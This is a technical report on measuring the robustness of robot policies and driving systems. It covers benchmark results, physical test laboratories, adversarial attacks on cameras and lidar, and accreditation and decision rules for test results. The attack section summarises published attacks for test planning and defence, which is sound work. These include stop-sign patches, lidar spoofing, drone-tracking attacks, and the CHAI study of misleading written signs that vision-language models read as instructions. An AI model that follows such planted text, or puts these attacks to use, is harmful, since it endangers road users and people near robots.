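None of these documents includes a measure of how much a learned policy's success rate falls when its camera shifts or someone rephrases the instruction. ISO 10218 is meant to limit harm. An arm that stops in time and keeps its contact force below the limit protects people nearby even when the policy makes a mistake, but it could still fail at every task. Safety is harder to separate from task success in walking robots, because they fall when the power is cut. The controller that keeps them upright is therefore part of the safety function, and if it is a neural network, its robustness affects safety.

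ISO 18646 and the F45 methods are easier to adapt because a laboratory can repeat their tests in changed conditions. It could run an obstacle avoidance test at 500 lux and again at 50 lux, then report any drop in performance. The laboratory would have to choose the conditions and the threshold itself. Fixed tasks such as opening a door also cover very little of what a VLA model might attempt. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of some learned safety functions but does not supply a test of this kind either.

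### A trial with a real robot

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a robot arm puts a mug on a shelf when conditions change. It chooses 50 starting positions that the developers did not use in training. From each position, it runs the arm's control policy once in normal conditions and once with each of five changes.

| Factor | Change | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pose | Camera turned by 5 degrees | Location of a printed marker in the image |
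| Lighting | 100 lux instead of 500 | Light meter on the table |
| Object | Five mugs new to the policy | Weight and label of each mug |
| Wording | "Put the cup away on the shelf" instead of "Put the mug on the shelf" | Text in the log |
| Disturbance | A motor pulls the mug 5 cm aside as the gripper approaches | Distance and time of the pull |

This makes 300 runs, or 25 hours at five minutes each. The laboratory uses a motor to create the disturbance because a person would pull at a slightly different moment each time, and the timing can affect how soon the robot responds. The robots in Barreiros and colleagues' study made ten movement steps a second and carried out eight steps before the network calculated new ones. If a mug moves just after a calculation, such a robot may not respond for 0.8 s.

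The trial by Barreiros and colleagues is a good model to follow. They trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks, and compared them with policies trained on a single task. The comparison used 1,800 real runs on two-armed robots, with 50 runs for each combination of task, policy and condition. Before each run, the operator moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid picture of the intended scene. The operator tried all the policies from the same starting position in random order, without knowing which was which, before setting up the next position.

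*The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) explains that with this interleaved order, gradual changes in the light, the robot's wear or the operator's attention affect all policies about equally. A robustness test should interleave the conditions as well. Remounting the camera between runs would take too long, but the laboratory can install a second camera in the shifted position and switch between the two in software.

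The Toyota study is less useful as a model for finding causes. In one set of real tests, the researchers moved the policies to a robot station that had supplied no training data for the task. The stations differ in both camera and robot layout, so a lower success rate cannot be attributed to either one alone. In another set, they used unfamiliar objects and added clutter at the same time. They also avoided changes that would have made the robot fail from many starting positions, which is sensible when comparing policies because such runs do not help tell them apart. However, a robustness test designed this way would miss the worst weaknesses.

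The study's evidence that broad training makes policies more robust comes mostly from simulation. After further training on each task, the broadly trained policies did significantly better than the single-task ones in 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and 10 of 16 under changed conditions. On real robots, they did so in 2 of 3 comparisons under normal conditions and 2 of 5 under changed conditions, but these comparisons are too few to show a trend.

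### Resets, stopping rules and human help

Even 50 runs per condition give a rough estimate of the drop in success rate. If success falls from 80% to 60%, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 38 points, though matching starting positions between conditions can narrow it. With ten runs per condition, the interval includes zero. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with real robots, gives each policy ten runs per task and has three people score every recording without knowing which policy it shows. Blind scoring by three people makes the scores more reliable but does not make up for the small number of runs.

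The comparison also depends on whether the operator restores the scene. *Mulligan* (2026) provides videos of its runs and the list of starting positions so that readers can check the resets. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) reports a blind trial with 420 runs. The researchers excluded five layouts before scoring because they could not reproduce them reliably. All five began with a lid on a mat.

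Stopping rules can change a result more than many perturbations do. Toyota's operators ended a run when the robot succeeded, behaved dangerously, or stopped making progress. Under this rule, one single-task policy turned a mug the right way up in 84% of real runs, but in only 46% when the researchers applied the simulator's time limit to the same runs. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), with 2,518 policy runs on low-cost arms, had no standard time limits and let the operator decide when to end a run. If a perturbation slows a robot down, an operator who waits longer will record a smaller drop in success.

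The plan should also count a run as a failure if a person helps, such as by nudging the mug back within reach, and the report should state how often this happened. Otherwise, a robot that needs more help in low light could appear just as successful there as in brighter light. Scorers also make mistakes. When other people at Toyota checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs, they disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts. An error of that size matters little if the success rate drops by 20 percentage points, but a great deal if it drops by 2.

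Because people spend so much time resetting scenes, some researchers automate the work. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes an earlier system, AutoEval, that learned to reset the scene itself. *ScaleEvals* (2026) skips resets, so the robot starts each attempt with the objects wherever the last one left them. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within reach, and limits on speed and force reduce the risk of damage. This method produces many runs with little human work, but each policy creates its own starting positions, so a policy that leaves a mug in an easy place gets an easier test.

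### Robustness benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Simulation allows much larger samples. Many recent benchmarks build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for one robot arm, on which the best open models succeed in 93% to 98% of runs. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies seven kinds of change to these tasks to create 10,030 variants. The table shows success rates for Physical Intelligence's π0 model and a version of the openly available OpenVLA-OFT. The last column shows results for OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more than 20,000 successful runs with similar changes.

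| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All variants | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% |

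Without any changes, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 97.6%, so their overall drops were about 41 and 30 points. Some of the changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. They moved the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or up to twice as far away, which is much more than it would move if someone bumped into the tripod.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested nine models in 881,500 simulated runs with 11 changes to the hardware, such as a moved camera, worn gripper pads or a faulty calibration, each at five levels of severity. Among the eight models that completed every test, the average success rate fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest level, which included turning the camera by 2 degrees. It was 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Everyday drift therefore had little effect on these models, but a badly remounted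 camera could make them fail much more often.

The same tests show why a plan should include faults that do not show in the camera image. If the calibration between camera and arm is off by 10 degrees, a 20 cm movement ends about 3.5 cm from the intended point, although the image looked normal beforehand. Training OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus's changes raised its success rate with a turned camera from 70% to 87%, but barely affected it with a faulty calibration (67% before, 66% after). By contrast, X-VLA, which outputs target positions instead of relative movements, succeeded in 97% of runs with a faulty calibration and 33% with a turned camera.

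A model can score well on reworded instructions because it ignores them, and this largely explains how OpenVLA-OFT coped with new wording. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether, the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to fetch the original object. A wording test therefore needs instructions that change the meaning as well as ones that preserve it.

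Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each combination of changes and consistently found lower success than the separate results would predict if the effects were independent. For example, if a camera shift alone leaves 60% of normal success and image noise alone leaves 80%, independent effects would together leave 48%. The finding supports the requirement in ISO's draft to test meaningful combinations as well as single changes.

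Benchmarks can also give contradictory results. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 changes at three strengths, in 93,800 runs including the unchanged ones. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. At the highest strength, losing the readings of the arm's position cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 7% of its normal level. But when Cui and colleagues completely corrupted the same model's position readings in one group of tasks, it still succeeded 97% of the time.

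The software around the models may explain part of the disagreement. In unchanged runs, the model UniVLA succeeded 79% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests and 95% of the time in Fei and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues stopped every run after 220 steps, so a slow attempt that would have succeeded counted as a failure. Until someone reproduces both results with the same software, neither is a safe basis for deciding whether a robot can do without its position sensors.

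*Flex-π* (2026) reports a serious fault in the released LIBERO-Plus code, which added information from file names to the instructions in the six categories where the wording was supposed to stay the same. A test that moved the camera, for example, also changed the text the model received. Anyone who compares LIBERO-Plus scores should check which version of the code produced them.

### Newer models lose less

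Several newer models have smaller drops. The table gives LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus results for a version of ABot-M0 tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), ME-U0 from *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), TOVS from *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 16.7 points |
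| ME-U0 | 99.0% | 82.5% | 16.5 points |
| TOVS | 98.1% | 85.2% | 12.9 points |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% | 10.4 points |

A 10-point drop is much smaller than the 30- or 40-point drops of the earlier models, but the improvement is uneven. *ΔWAM* reports 96.2% success with changed starting poses, where π0 almost always failed, but its method does not solve the problem of changed viewpoints. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six recent models averaged only 58% success with a changed camera and 60% with changes to the robot.

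Policies designed for varied camera positions do better. In the simulated tests in *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5, the successor to π0, lost 16 points with camera positions not used in training, while the new model lost 0.8. Tests with real cameras are harder. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports 30 runs per task with a camera position held back from training. The improved policy succeeded in all 30 runs with a laptop lid but in only 14 with a headphone stand, which requires finer alignment. The comparison policy succeeded in 5 of the headphone-stand runs.

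A simulated score can be a poor predictor of success on a real robot. TOVS scored 98% on LIBERO and 85% on LIBERO-Plus, both in simulation, but succeeded in only 49 of 80 runs (61%) on four real tasks. The real tasks were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of moving from simulation to a real robot. TOVS still did better than π0.5, which succeeded in 34 runs, so the training method helped on real robots too.

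### LNE's robot laboratory

A developer who wants an outside test can take a robot to LE.IA, the AI evaluation laboratory of LNE in France. It has three platforms, which differ in how much of the robot is real.

LE.IA Simulation tests a model of the robot and can create several million variations of its surroundings. LNE notes that this evaluates only the algorithm, without the control loop or the robot's data-processing time. In LE.IA Immersion, the real robot stands inside a 300-degree screen. A motion-capture system tracks it, and its digital twin in the simulator makes the same movements, so the projected scene can change as the robot moves. agrifoodTEF's *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)* mentions settings such as a road or the inside of an apartment, with different weather, sound and lighting. Like other hardware-in-the-loop tests, LE.IA Immersion can reveal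 slow processing, but a distance sensor measures the distance to the screen rather than to the projected objects, and a gripper cannot pick those objects up.

LE.IA Action provides real obstacles and physical contact. LNE can build rough ground or a maze for mobile robots, and set up handles, valves and positioning tasks for arms. The modules are based on designs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cameras track the movements, and a climatic chamber varies the temperature. A laboratory with all three platforms could search for weak points in simulation, check the robot's reactions in front of the screen, and run the slow physical tests only for the conditions that caused problems.

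LNE also offers physical tests for farm robots through agrifoodTEF, part of a European programme of test facilities. According to agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments*, the work begins with several meetings to agree on a strategy and procedure. LNE then tests the robot, which has to fit into the facility, at its site in Trappes and gives the company a report. The process takes 3 to 12 months, depending on the system and the number of parameters.

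agrifoodTEF advertises reproducible tests of tasks such as navigation and picking. It also says that testing in controlled conditions helps companies achieve consistent performance across different environments. That depends on which environments the tests include, since a robot that picks tomatoes reliably in a hall in Trappes may still fail in wet leaves or low sun. LNE adapts the facility, procedure and metrics to each customer, which makes sense for such different machines, but "tested by LNE" then does not mean the same thing for two robots. Besides the test conditions and thresholds, a buyer should ask for the software version, because a developer may well have replaced the policy by the end of a year-long campaign.

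### One plant or one contest is not enough

Suppose a robot that packs parts in one factory fails every time low sun shines into its camera, which happens during 1% of its working hours, and succeeds 99% of the time otherwise. Its overall success rate is still 98%. That figure is useful to the factory's owner, but it doesn't show that the robot always fails in low sun, and it doesn't predict how the robot would perform in a sunnier building. Even 100,000 runs in that factory would share one camera mount, one set of lamps and one group of operators who know how to keep the robot away from situations it handles badly.

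A simulated contest has a similar weakness if every entrant faces the same standard conditions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on standard LIBERO but fell to an average of 74% under the perturbations. OpenPI ranked below several models on the standard tasks but had the best average under the perturbations, at 85%. A contest that includes perturbations is better, but entrants can train for the published ones, as OpenVLA-OFT's improvement with moved cameras shows.

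A factory can use its operating records as evidence of robustness if it logs the lighting, camera alignment, part type and every human intervention for each run. Engineers can then compare success rates across conditions and see which conditions rarely occurred. They have to create those rare conditions themselves, for example by aiming a lamp at the camera during a planned stop and running the same parts with the lamp on and off.

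## Testing against deliberate attacks on sensors

A tester can aim a lamp at a robot's camera to simulate either low sun or a deliberate attack. To simulate the sun, the tester uses angles and brightness that occur in the building where the robot works, but to simulate an attack, the tester looks for the lamp setting that does the most harm.

### The worst case within a budget

The search for attacks needs limits, because any camera fails if someone paints over the lens. The test plan states what the attacker may change, by how much, from what distance and with how many attempts. For the braking car, it might allow one altered object beside the road but no contact with the car.

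The plan also states what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the network and its weights. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) consider this realistic because an attacker can rent or buy the same model of car and reverse-engineer its software. In a black-box test, the attacker has neither. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of camera attacks on driving models, assumes an attacker who cannot even try inputs on the target but can develop attacks on a similar network.

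Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of cases the machine gets wrong under attack, out of those it handles correctly without the attack. They calculate it like the failure rate in artificial fog: if an attack hides 22 of the 92 pedestrians that a detector normally finds, the rate is 24%. The test plan should include a control, such as a plain patch of the same size, because covering part of a sign can hide it from the detector whatever the patch's pattern.

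A low failure rate over random conditions says very little about this figure. Suppose a detector's score simply adds up the 8,112 values of a 52 × 52 pixel colour image, with weights that all have the same size *w* but differ in sign. Random noise that moves every value up or down by *ε* mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the score by

*εw*√8112 ≈ 90*εw*

An attacker who chooses the direction of change for each value shifts the score by 8,112*εw*, 90 times as far as the noise did, without changing any pixel more than the noise did. Small changes can add up in a similar way in real networks, although these are not simple sums.

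The same problem arises on a test track. If one in 100,000 sticker designs hides a sign from the network, 299 runs with random designs have a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker who can try designs on a copy of the network may need to find only one. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret because, unlike a series of random runs without failures, it gives no upper limit on the risk. Only a proof can show that no change within a given region causes a failure.

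### Altered objects, false signals and interference

The simplest attacks to test are digital ones, which change the image after the camera has recorded it. They can be tested without a track, but carrying them out on a real car requires access to its electronics. Physical attacks alter something that the sensor observes, such as a sign or the surface of a vehicle. An attacker can also send false signals to a sensor, for example by using laser light to make a lidar detect points where there is nothing or miss a real object. *PaniCar* (2025) lists earlier tests of commercial driver-assistance systems that used projected images, infrared light and attacks on radar, ultrasonic and satellite-positioning sensors.

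Sound or electromagnetic waves can disturb the sensor's hardware itself. Manufacturers test electronics for electromagnetic compatibility, but *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate interference can make lidars malfunction even after strict compatibility testing. Those tests cover interference from ordinary equipment, which is rarely aimed at one sensor's weak point.

Written signs can also mislead machines controlled by vision-language models, which may process the text as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on models for driving, emergency landing and object tracking, and on a few tasks with a real robotic vehicle. The most successful attack, on a drone's tracking system, worked 95.5% of the time, according to The Decoder. In one case, the drone incorrectly identified a civilian car with a false label as the police car it was searching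 for.

### From a missed detection to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on a detector affect the rest of the car. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 m, and recorded how often four detectors missed them. They then applied these miss rates to a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The attacks had success rates of 5% to 71% against the detectors, but the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds.

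Distance and tracking explain most of this. At 20 to 25 m, one attack reduced the share of frames in which a detector found the sign from 80% to 38%. But between 15 and 20 m, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames. At 30 mph (48 km/h) the car needs only about 15 m to brake, so the tracking software registered the sign in time to brake.

The figure of 71% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the share of frames in which the detector missed the altered sign, averaged over nine distance ranges. In five of those ranges, the detector never found the unaltered sign either, and its average miss rate for the unaltered sign across all nine was 66%.

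Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take the whole car into account, and the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The violation rate of zero in the original test therefore applied only to those particular attacks, and the car was much less robust than it had seemed.

Viewing angle and surroundings also affect how well an attack works. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems, an altered patch clearly reduced detection when a vehicle passed in the opposite direction but had little effect in a right turn. Camouflage showed the opposite pattern. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% on a 1:18 scale model of a car. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

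Tests on recorded data can also understate the effect on a real car. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared 72 camera and lidar perturbations on recorded data, on the car's hardware and on a full-size vehicle. None was an attack, but some camera perturbations that had little effect on recordings made the real car's control unstable. A laboratory that track-tests only the strongest digital attacks could therefore miss the most dangerous ones. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for attack tests, supports running the same closed-loop test in software, with real hardware and with a real vehicle.

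### Four commercial cars and 90 runs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack with altered signs on a commercial car's sign recognition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, examined how widely such attacks work by testing published attacks on four car models, in 30 combinations with three runs each.

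Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two, both against one car's recognition of stop signs, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6 in 90 runs, or 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

One likely reason is that commercial systems often keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, for up to 60 s in these tests. An attack meant to hide a sign must therefore work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. The same memory makes it easier to fake a sign that does not exist. An attack that works in half of the frames could fail every time at hiding a sign but succeed every time at faking one, so a laboratory should report success per approach as well as per frame.

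The study is good evidence that published success rates do not carry over to commercial cars. It is weaker evidence about any one combination, because three failed attacks in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%. The cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park in sunshine. At that speed, a sign readable over the last 20 m stays readable for 9 s, compared with 1.4 s at 50 km/h. The slow approach gave the cars many more chances to recognise the sign, so the attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds.

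### Newer tests of complete machines

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, studied false lidar signals, which earlier researchers had tested only in controlled settings. They report that the attack made objects disappear from the lidar data of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, with a success rate of at least 96%, and that it worked from up to 110 m away. However, the test in which driving software controlled the vehicle was run at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road. The high-speed test therefore shows that the sensor loses the object, and the low-speed test shows that the vehicle then fails to respond to it. Nobody has yet shown both in one run, because it could end in a serious crash.

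Other lidar tests have similar limits. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that, with three common positioning methods, false signals shifted the estimated position of real ground vehicles by more than 4.2 m, which exceeds the width of a typical lane. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which used mirrors to mislead a lidar, covers only low speeds, dry weather and one family of sensors.

Drones are easier to test in full because a crash does less damage. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a person at a constant distance. With full knowledge of the tracking network, they drew their own drone dangerously close in every closed-loop test. They also affected three commercial drones without that knowledge, capturing or crashing some of them.

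Chen and colleagues studied what happens after an attack succeeds. They connected the driver-assistance software openpilot to a simulator and inserted errors of the size that earlier attacks had caused, running 120 simulations for each type of error. Every run without safeguards ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that different safeguards prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance to the car ahead | False steering path | Both errors |
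|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limits on commands and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

An independent sensor helped greatly when the attack falsified the distance, but did little against steering errors. When the attack caused both errors, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver and automatic braking together, because the braking system overrode the driver's steering. Testing each safeguard separately would have missed this conflict. The results don't measure how often a real attack would succeed, because every attack run began with an attack that had already succeeded. Even without an attack, the software-controlled car crashed in half of the runs in which the car ahead braked suddenly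 to a stop.

### What the standards ask for

ISO's draft on statistical methods covers measuring adversarial robustness in two sentences. The tester computes the suggested measure, the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and may use well-known digital methods to find the changes. That maximum is a budget in the sense above, but only for pixels. The clause has no attacker model, no physical test and no requirement to include tracking or braking. A laboratory could follow it exactly and get a result like the 71% for the stop signs.

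UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) addresses deliberate attacks by making cybersecurity part of road vehicle approval. According to *UN R155 compliance*, by the vehicle security company VicOne, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system and must prove that each vehicle type is protected. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

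Manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these requirements. Its central step is a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list possible attacks and rate the harm and feasibility of each. For the braking car, they might judge that an altered stop sign is cheap to make but hard to make reliable, while false lidar signals are reliable but difficult to produce. The ratings help engineers decide which attacks to test on the track, but not how many approaches to run, at what speeds, or what success rate to accept.

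Regulation No. 155 also has an annex with examples of threats and countermeasures. A workshop of regulators concluded that the risk assessment had the greatest effect and warned against using the annex as a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155*. The warning is sensible, especially for sensors. A British proposal to revise the annex, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), covers false messages, malicious code, unauthorised access and similar threats to data and communications. An altered sign involves none of these, because the camera records it correctly and every message inside the car is genuine.

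Even for false signals, the countermeasure may be outside the manufacturer's control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an SAE International expert told regulators in 2023 that cryptographic authentication could protect satellite-positioning signals, but objected to listing it in the annex before it was widely available in production.

### How much priority attacks deserve

Some engineers would rather spend track time on tests other than deliberate attacks. Most published attacks failed on commercial cars, and the original stop-sign attacks never made the simulated car run a sign. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can also remove the sign. Dark clothing, rain and roadworks cause failures every day without any attack.

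The opposing argument is that tests with weak attacks have made systems look safer than they were. Wang and colleagues' redesigned attacks are the clearest example. Xie and colleagues designed their drone attack to get past software that checks whether a tracked object moves consistently, and Sato and colleagues' attack can work even against newer lidars that mark their own pulses to recognise false ones. Attacks also scale differently from weather, because all cars of one model may run the same network. An attack that succeeds in three runs out of three is then a problem for every owner of that model, even if 28 other combinations fail.

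The second argument is the stronger reason to test, because the low success rates come mostly from attacks that were not designed for the cars they were tried on. Attacks still need not get as much track time as rain, because a manufacturer can search for them mainly in simulation, with full knowledge of its own network, and then track-test those that make the whole simulated car stop late or collide. It should start with attacks that need little money or skill. An independent sensor for emergency braking is a good early investment because it also helps when the camera fails in glare or fog.

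Defences should also be tested against attackers who know how they work. If a filter blocks 95% of known attack patterns, the tester should next use full knowledge of the filter to search for patterns that it lets through, and report the success rate of those patterns instead of the 95% figure.

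## What makes a laboratory's result trustworthy

A track laboratory reports that a car braked to a stop 0.30 m short of a pedestrian dummy. An official reading the report cannot tell from this number whether the instruments were accurate, whether the laboratory discarded runs that went badly, or whether the cars on sale still run the same software. ISO and IEC have therefore set requirements for organisations that produce such results, and accreditation bodies check whether an organisation meets them.

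### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Companies use the word "certified" loosely, and it can refer to the outcome of four different activities.

| Activity | Standard | Example for the braking car | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | A laboratory measures how far from the dummy the car stops | Test report on that car |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | An inspector examines the design and its documents, partly by professional judgement | Inspection report |
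| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certification body reviews the evidence and decides whether the model meets a standard | Certificate for the model |
| Accreditation | ISO/IEC 17011 | An accreditation body assesses the laboratory, inspector or certifier | Certificate with a list of activities |

Accreditation covers only a listed set of activities, called the scope. A laboratory accredited for brake tests may also sell fog tests, but its accreditation is no evidence that it does them well. Certification can cover a process instead of a product. For example, LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* describes a voluntary scheme that covers how a company develops AI, so the certificate does not establish how a particular robot performs.

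Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Those that pass can join an international arrangement under which a report from an accredited laboratory in one country counts in the others, as ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) explains. ILAC, the association of accreditation bodies that ran the arrangement at the time, is now Global ACI, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* by UKAS, the UK's accreditation body.

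### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires on the track

A laboratory needs evidence that its method measures what it should. If it follows a published method, such as ISO's test for emergency braking, it has to show that it can carry it out correctly. If it designs its own method, such as a fog test, it has to validate it. It could check that the test distinguishes between two detectors whose performance differed clearly in real fog, and that two teams of technicians get similar results.

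Calibration compares an instrument with a more accurate reference. A measurement is traceable if a documented chain of such comparisons leads back to the SI units. AB Dynamics (2026), a British maker of robots that drive cars in track tests, announced in January 2026 that UKAS had accredited its calibration of these robots. The service covers the pedal robots' force, the steering robots' torque and their controllers' voltage control. If two laboratories use robots calibrated this way and both command 200 N on a pedal, they can show that they apply nearly the same force.

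Calibration cannot guarantee that the robot "will behave exactly as intended", although AB Dynamics (2026) told customers in a February interview that it would. A technician may still mount the robot badly or load the wrong path. Calibration also does not cover the 0.30 m figure, which comes from the positioning system. So far the accreditation applies only to the company's UK headquarters, and AB Dynamics was still exploring the same process for the platforms that carry dummies and other targets.

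The laboratory also has to estimate its measurement uncertainty. In an invented example, the standard uncertainty (roughly the typical error) is 5 cm for the car's position, 5 cm for the dummy's and 2 cm for the outline of the car's front. If the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is √(5² + 5² + 2²) ≈ 7.3 cm. Laboratories usually double this to get the expanded uncertainty, which is about 15 cm here. The true value then has about a 95% chance of lying within 15 cm of the measured one.

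Records must be complete enough for someone else to reconstruct the test. For a car driven by a neural network, this means keeping the raw sensor data, the settings, the discarded runs and the exact software version. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, identifies the software well because it changes if anything in the file does.

The laboratory must look for pressures on its impartiality and reduce them. The manufacturer usually pays for the test, so the contract should make the fee independent of the result. The manufacturer's engineers may also want to attend, but only the laboratory's staff should decide whether a run is void.

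These requirements extend to the laboratory's own software. If a neural network finds the dummy's outline in the track video, an error in that network could be mistaken for an error by the car. The Dutch metrology institute VSL offers to check such programs. According to *Software validation services*, VSL usually runs the software on reference datasets and compares the results, without looking at the code. For AI, it designs a procedure with the customer, which can include robustness and adversarial tests. A laboratory can use the resulting declaration to support its accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. Because AI procedures vary, an assessor still has to check which tests VSL carried out.

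UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) helps laboratories and inspectors work out how existing requirements apply to the AI tools they use. The two organisations, which are the accreditation bodies of the UK and Germany, have not added new requirements for the use of these tools.

### One measurement and two verdicts

If a customer wants a pass or fail verdict, the laboratory needs a decision rule, which specifies how the verdict accounts for measurement uncertainty. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to agree on the rule with the customer unless the test standard already contains one. ILAC expects them to agree before the measurements, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

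Suppose the car must stop at least 0.20 m before the dummy. The laboratory measures 0.30 m with an expanded uncertainty of 0.15 m, so the true distance probably lies between 0.15 and 0.45 m, a range that extends below the limit.

Simple acceptance compares the measured value directly with the limit. The car passes because the measured 0.30 m is more than the 0.20 m minimum. A guard band moves the limit to allow for uncertainty. With a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty of 0.15 m, the laboratory must measure at least 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 m, so the car does not pass.

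The probability of a wrong pass explains the difference. The standard uncertainty is half the expanded uncertainty, or 0.075 m. The measured value is 0.10 m above the limit, or 1.33 standard uncertainties. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 9% chance that the true distance is below the 0.20 m limit. The table shows how the verdict changes with the risk the customer will accept.

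| Rule | Distance the laboratory must measure | Verdict at 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0.200 m | Pass |
| Risk of a wrong pass up to 10% | 0.296 m | Pass |
| Risk of a wrong pass up to 5% | 0.323 m | Fail |
| Guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty (about 2.5%) | 0.350 m | Fail |

The car fails under the last rule even though there is a 91% chance that it met the limit. ILAC therefore also describes a rule with four verdicts, under which this car would get a "conditional pass". That verdict is more informative, but a regulator must still decide whether to approve or reject the car.

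Under simple acceptance, a car measured at 0.30 m with an expanded uncertainty of 1 m would pass, even though the chance that it missed the limit would be 42%. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) therefore allows simple acceptance only if the uncertainty is also limited, and a customer who asks an accredited laboratory to ignore uncertainty cannot get an accredited verdict. TÜV Rheinland, a large testing company, describes a simple acceptance rule that does not consider measurement uncertainty, and acknowledges that the risk of a wrong verdict can reach 50% at the limit. UKAS has the better rule, because without a limit on uncertainty a laboratory could pass more cars by measuring them less carefully.

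Better instruments can also settle whether the car passes. If the laboratory reduces its expanded uncertainty to 0.05 m and again measures 0.30 m, the car passes even with the guard band, which now requires only 0.25 m.

ILAC states that whoever specifies the decision rule takes the risk of a wrong verdict. That works for a factory buying steel bolts, but when a carmaker orders a braking test, much of the risk falls on pedestrians, who have no part in the contract. The regulator or the test protocol should therefore set the rule for safety tests.

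### What is harder with AI

To check a weighing scale, a laboratory can use a mass of known weight. There is no agreed neural network, car or robot with a known level of robustness that could serve the same purpose. Laboratories can instead test the same product and compare their results, often with the normalised error:

*E*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their expanded uncertainties. A value between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. If one laboratory measures a stopping distance of 0.30 ± 0.15 m from the dummy and another measures 0.60 ± 0.10 m, the normalised error is about −1.7, which suggests that at least one laboratory made a mistake.

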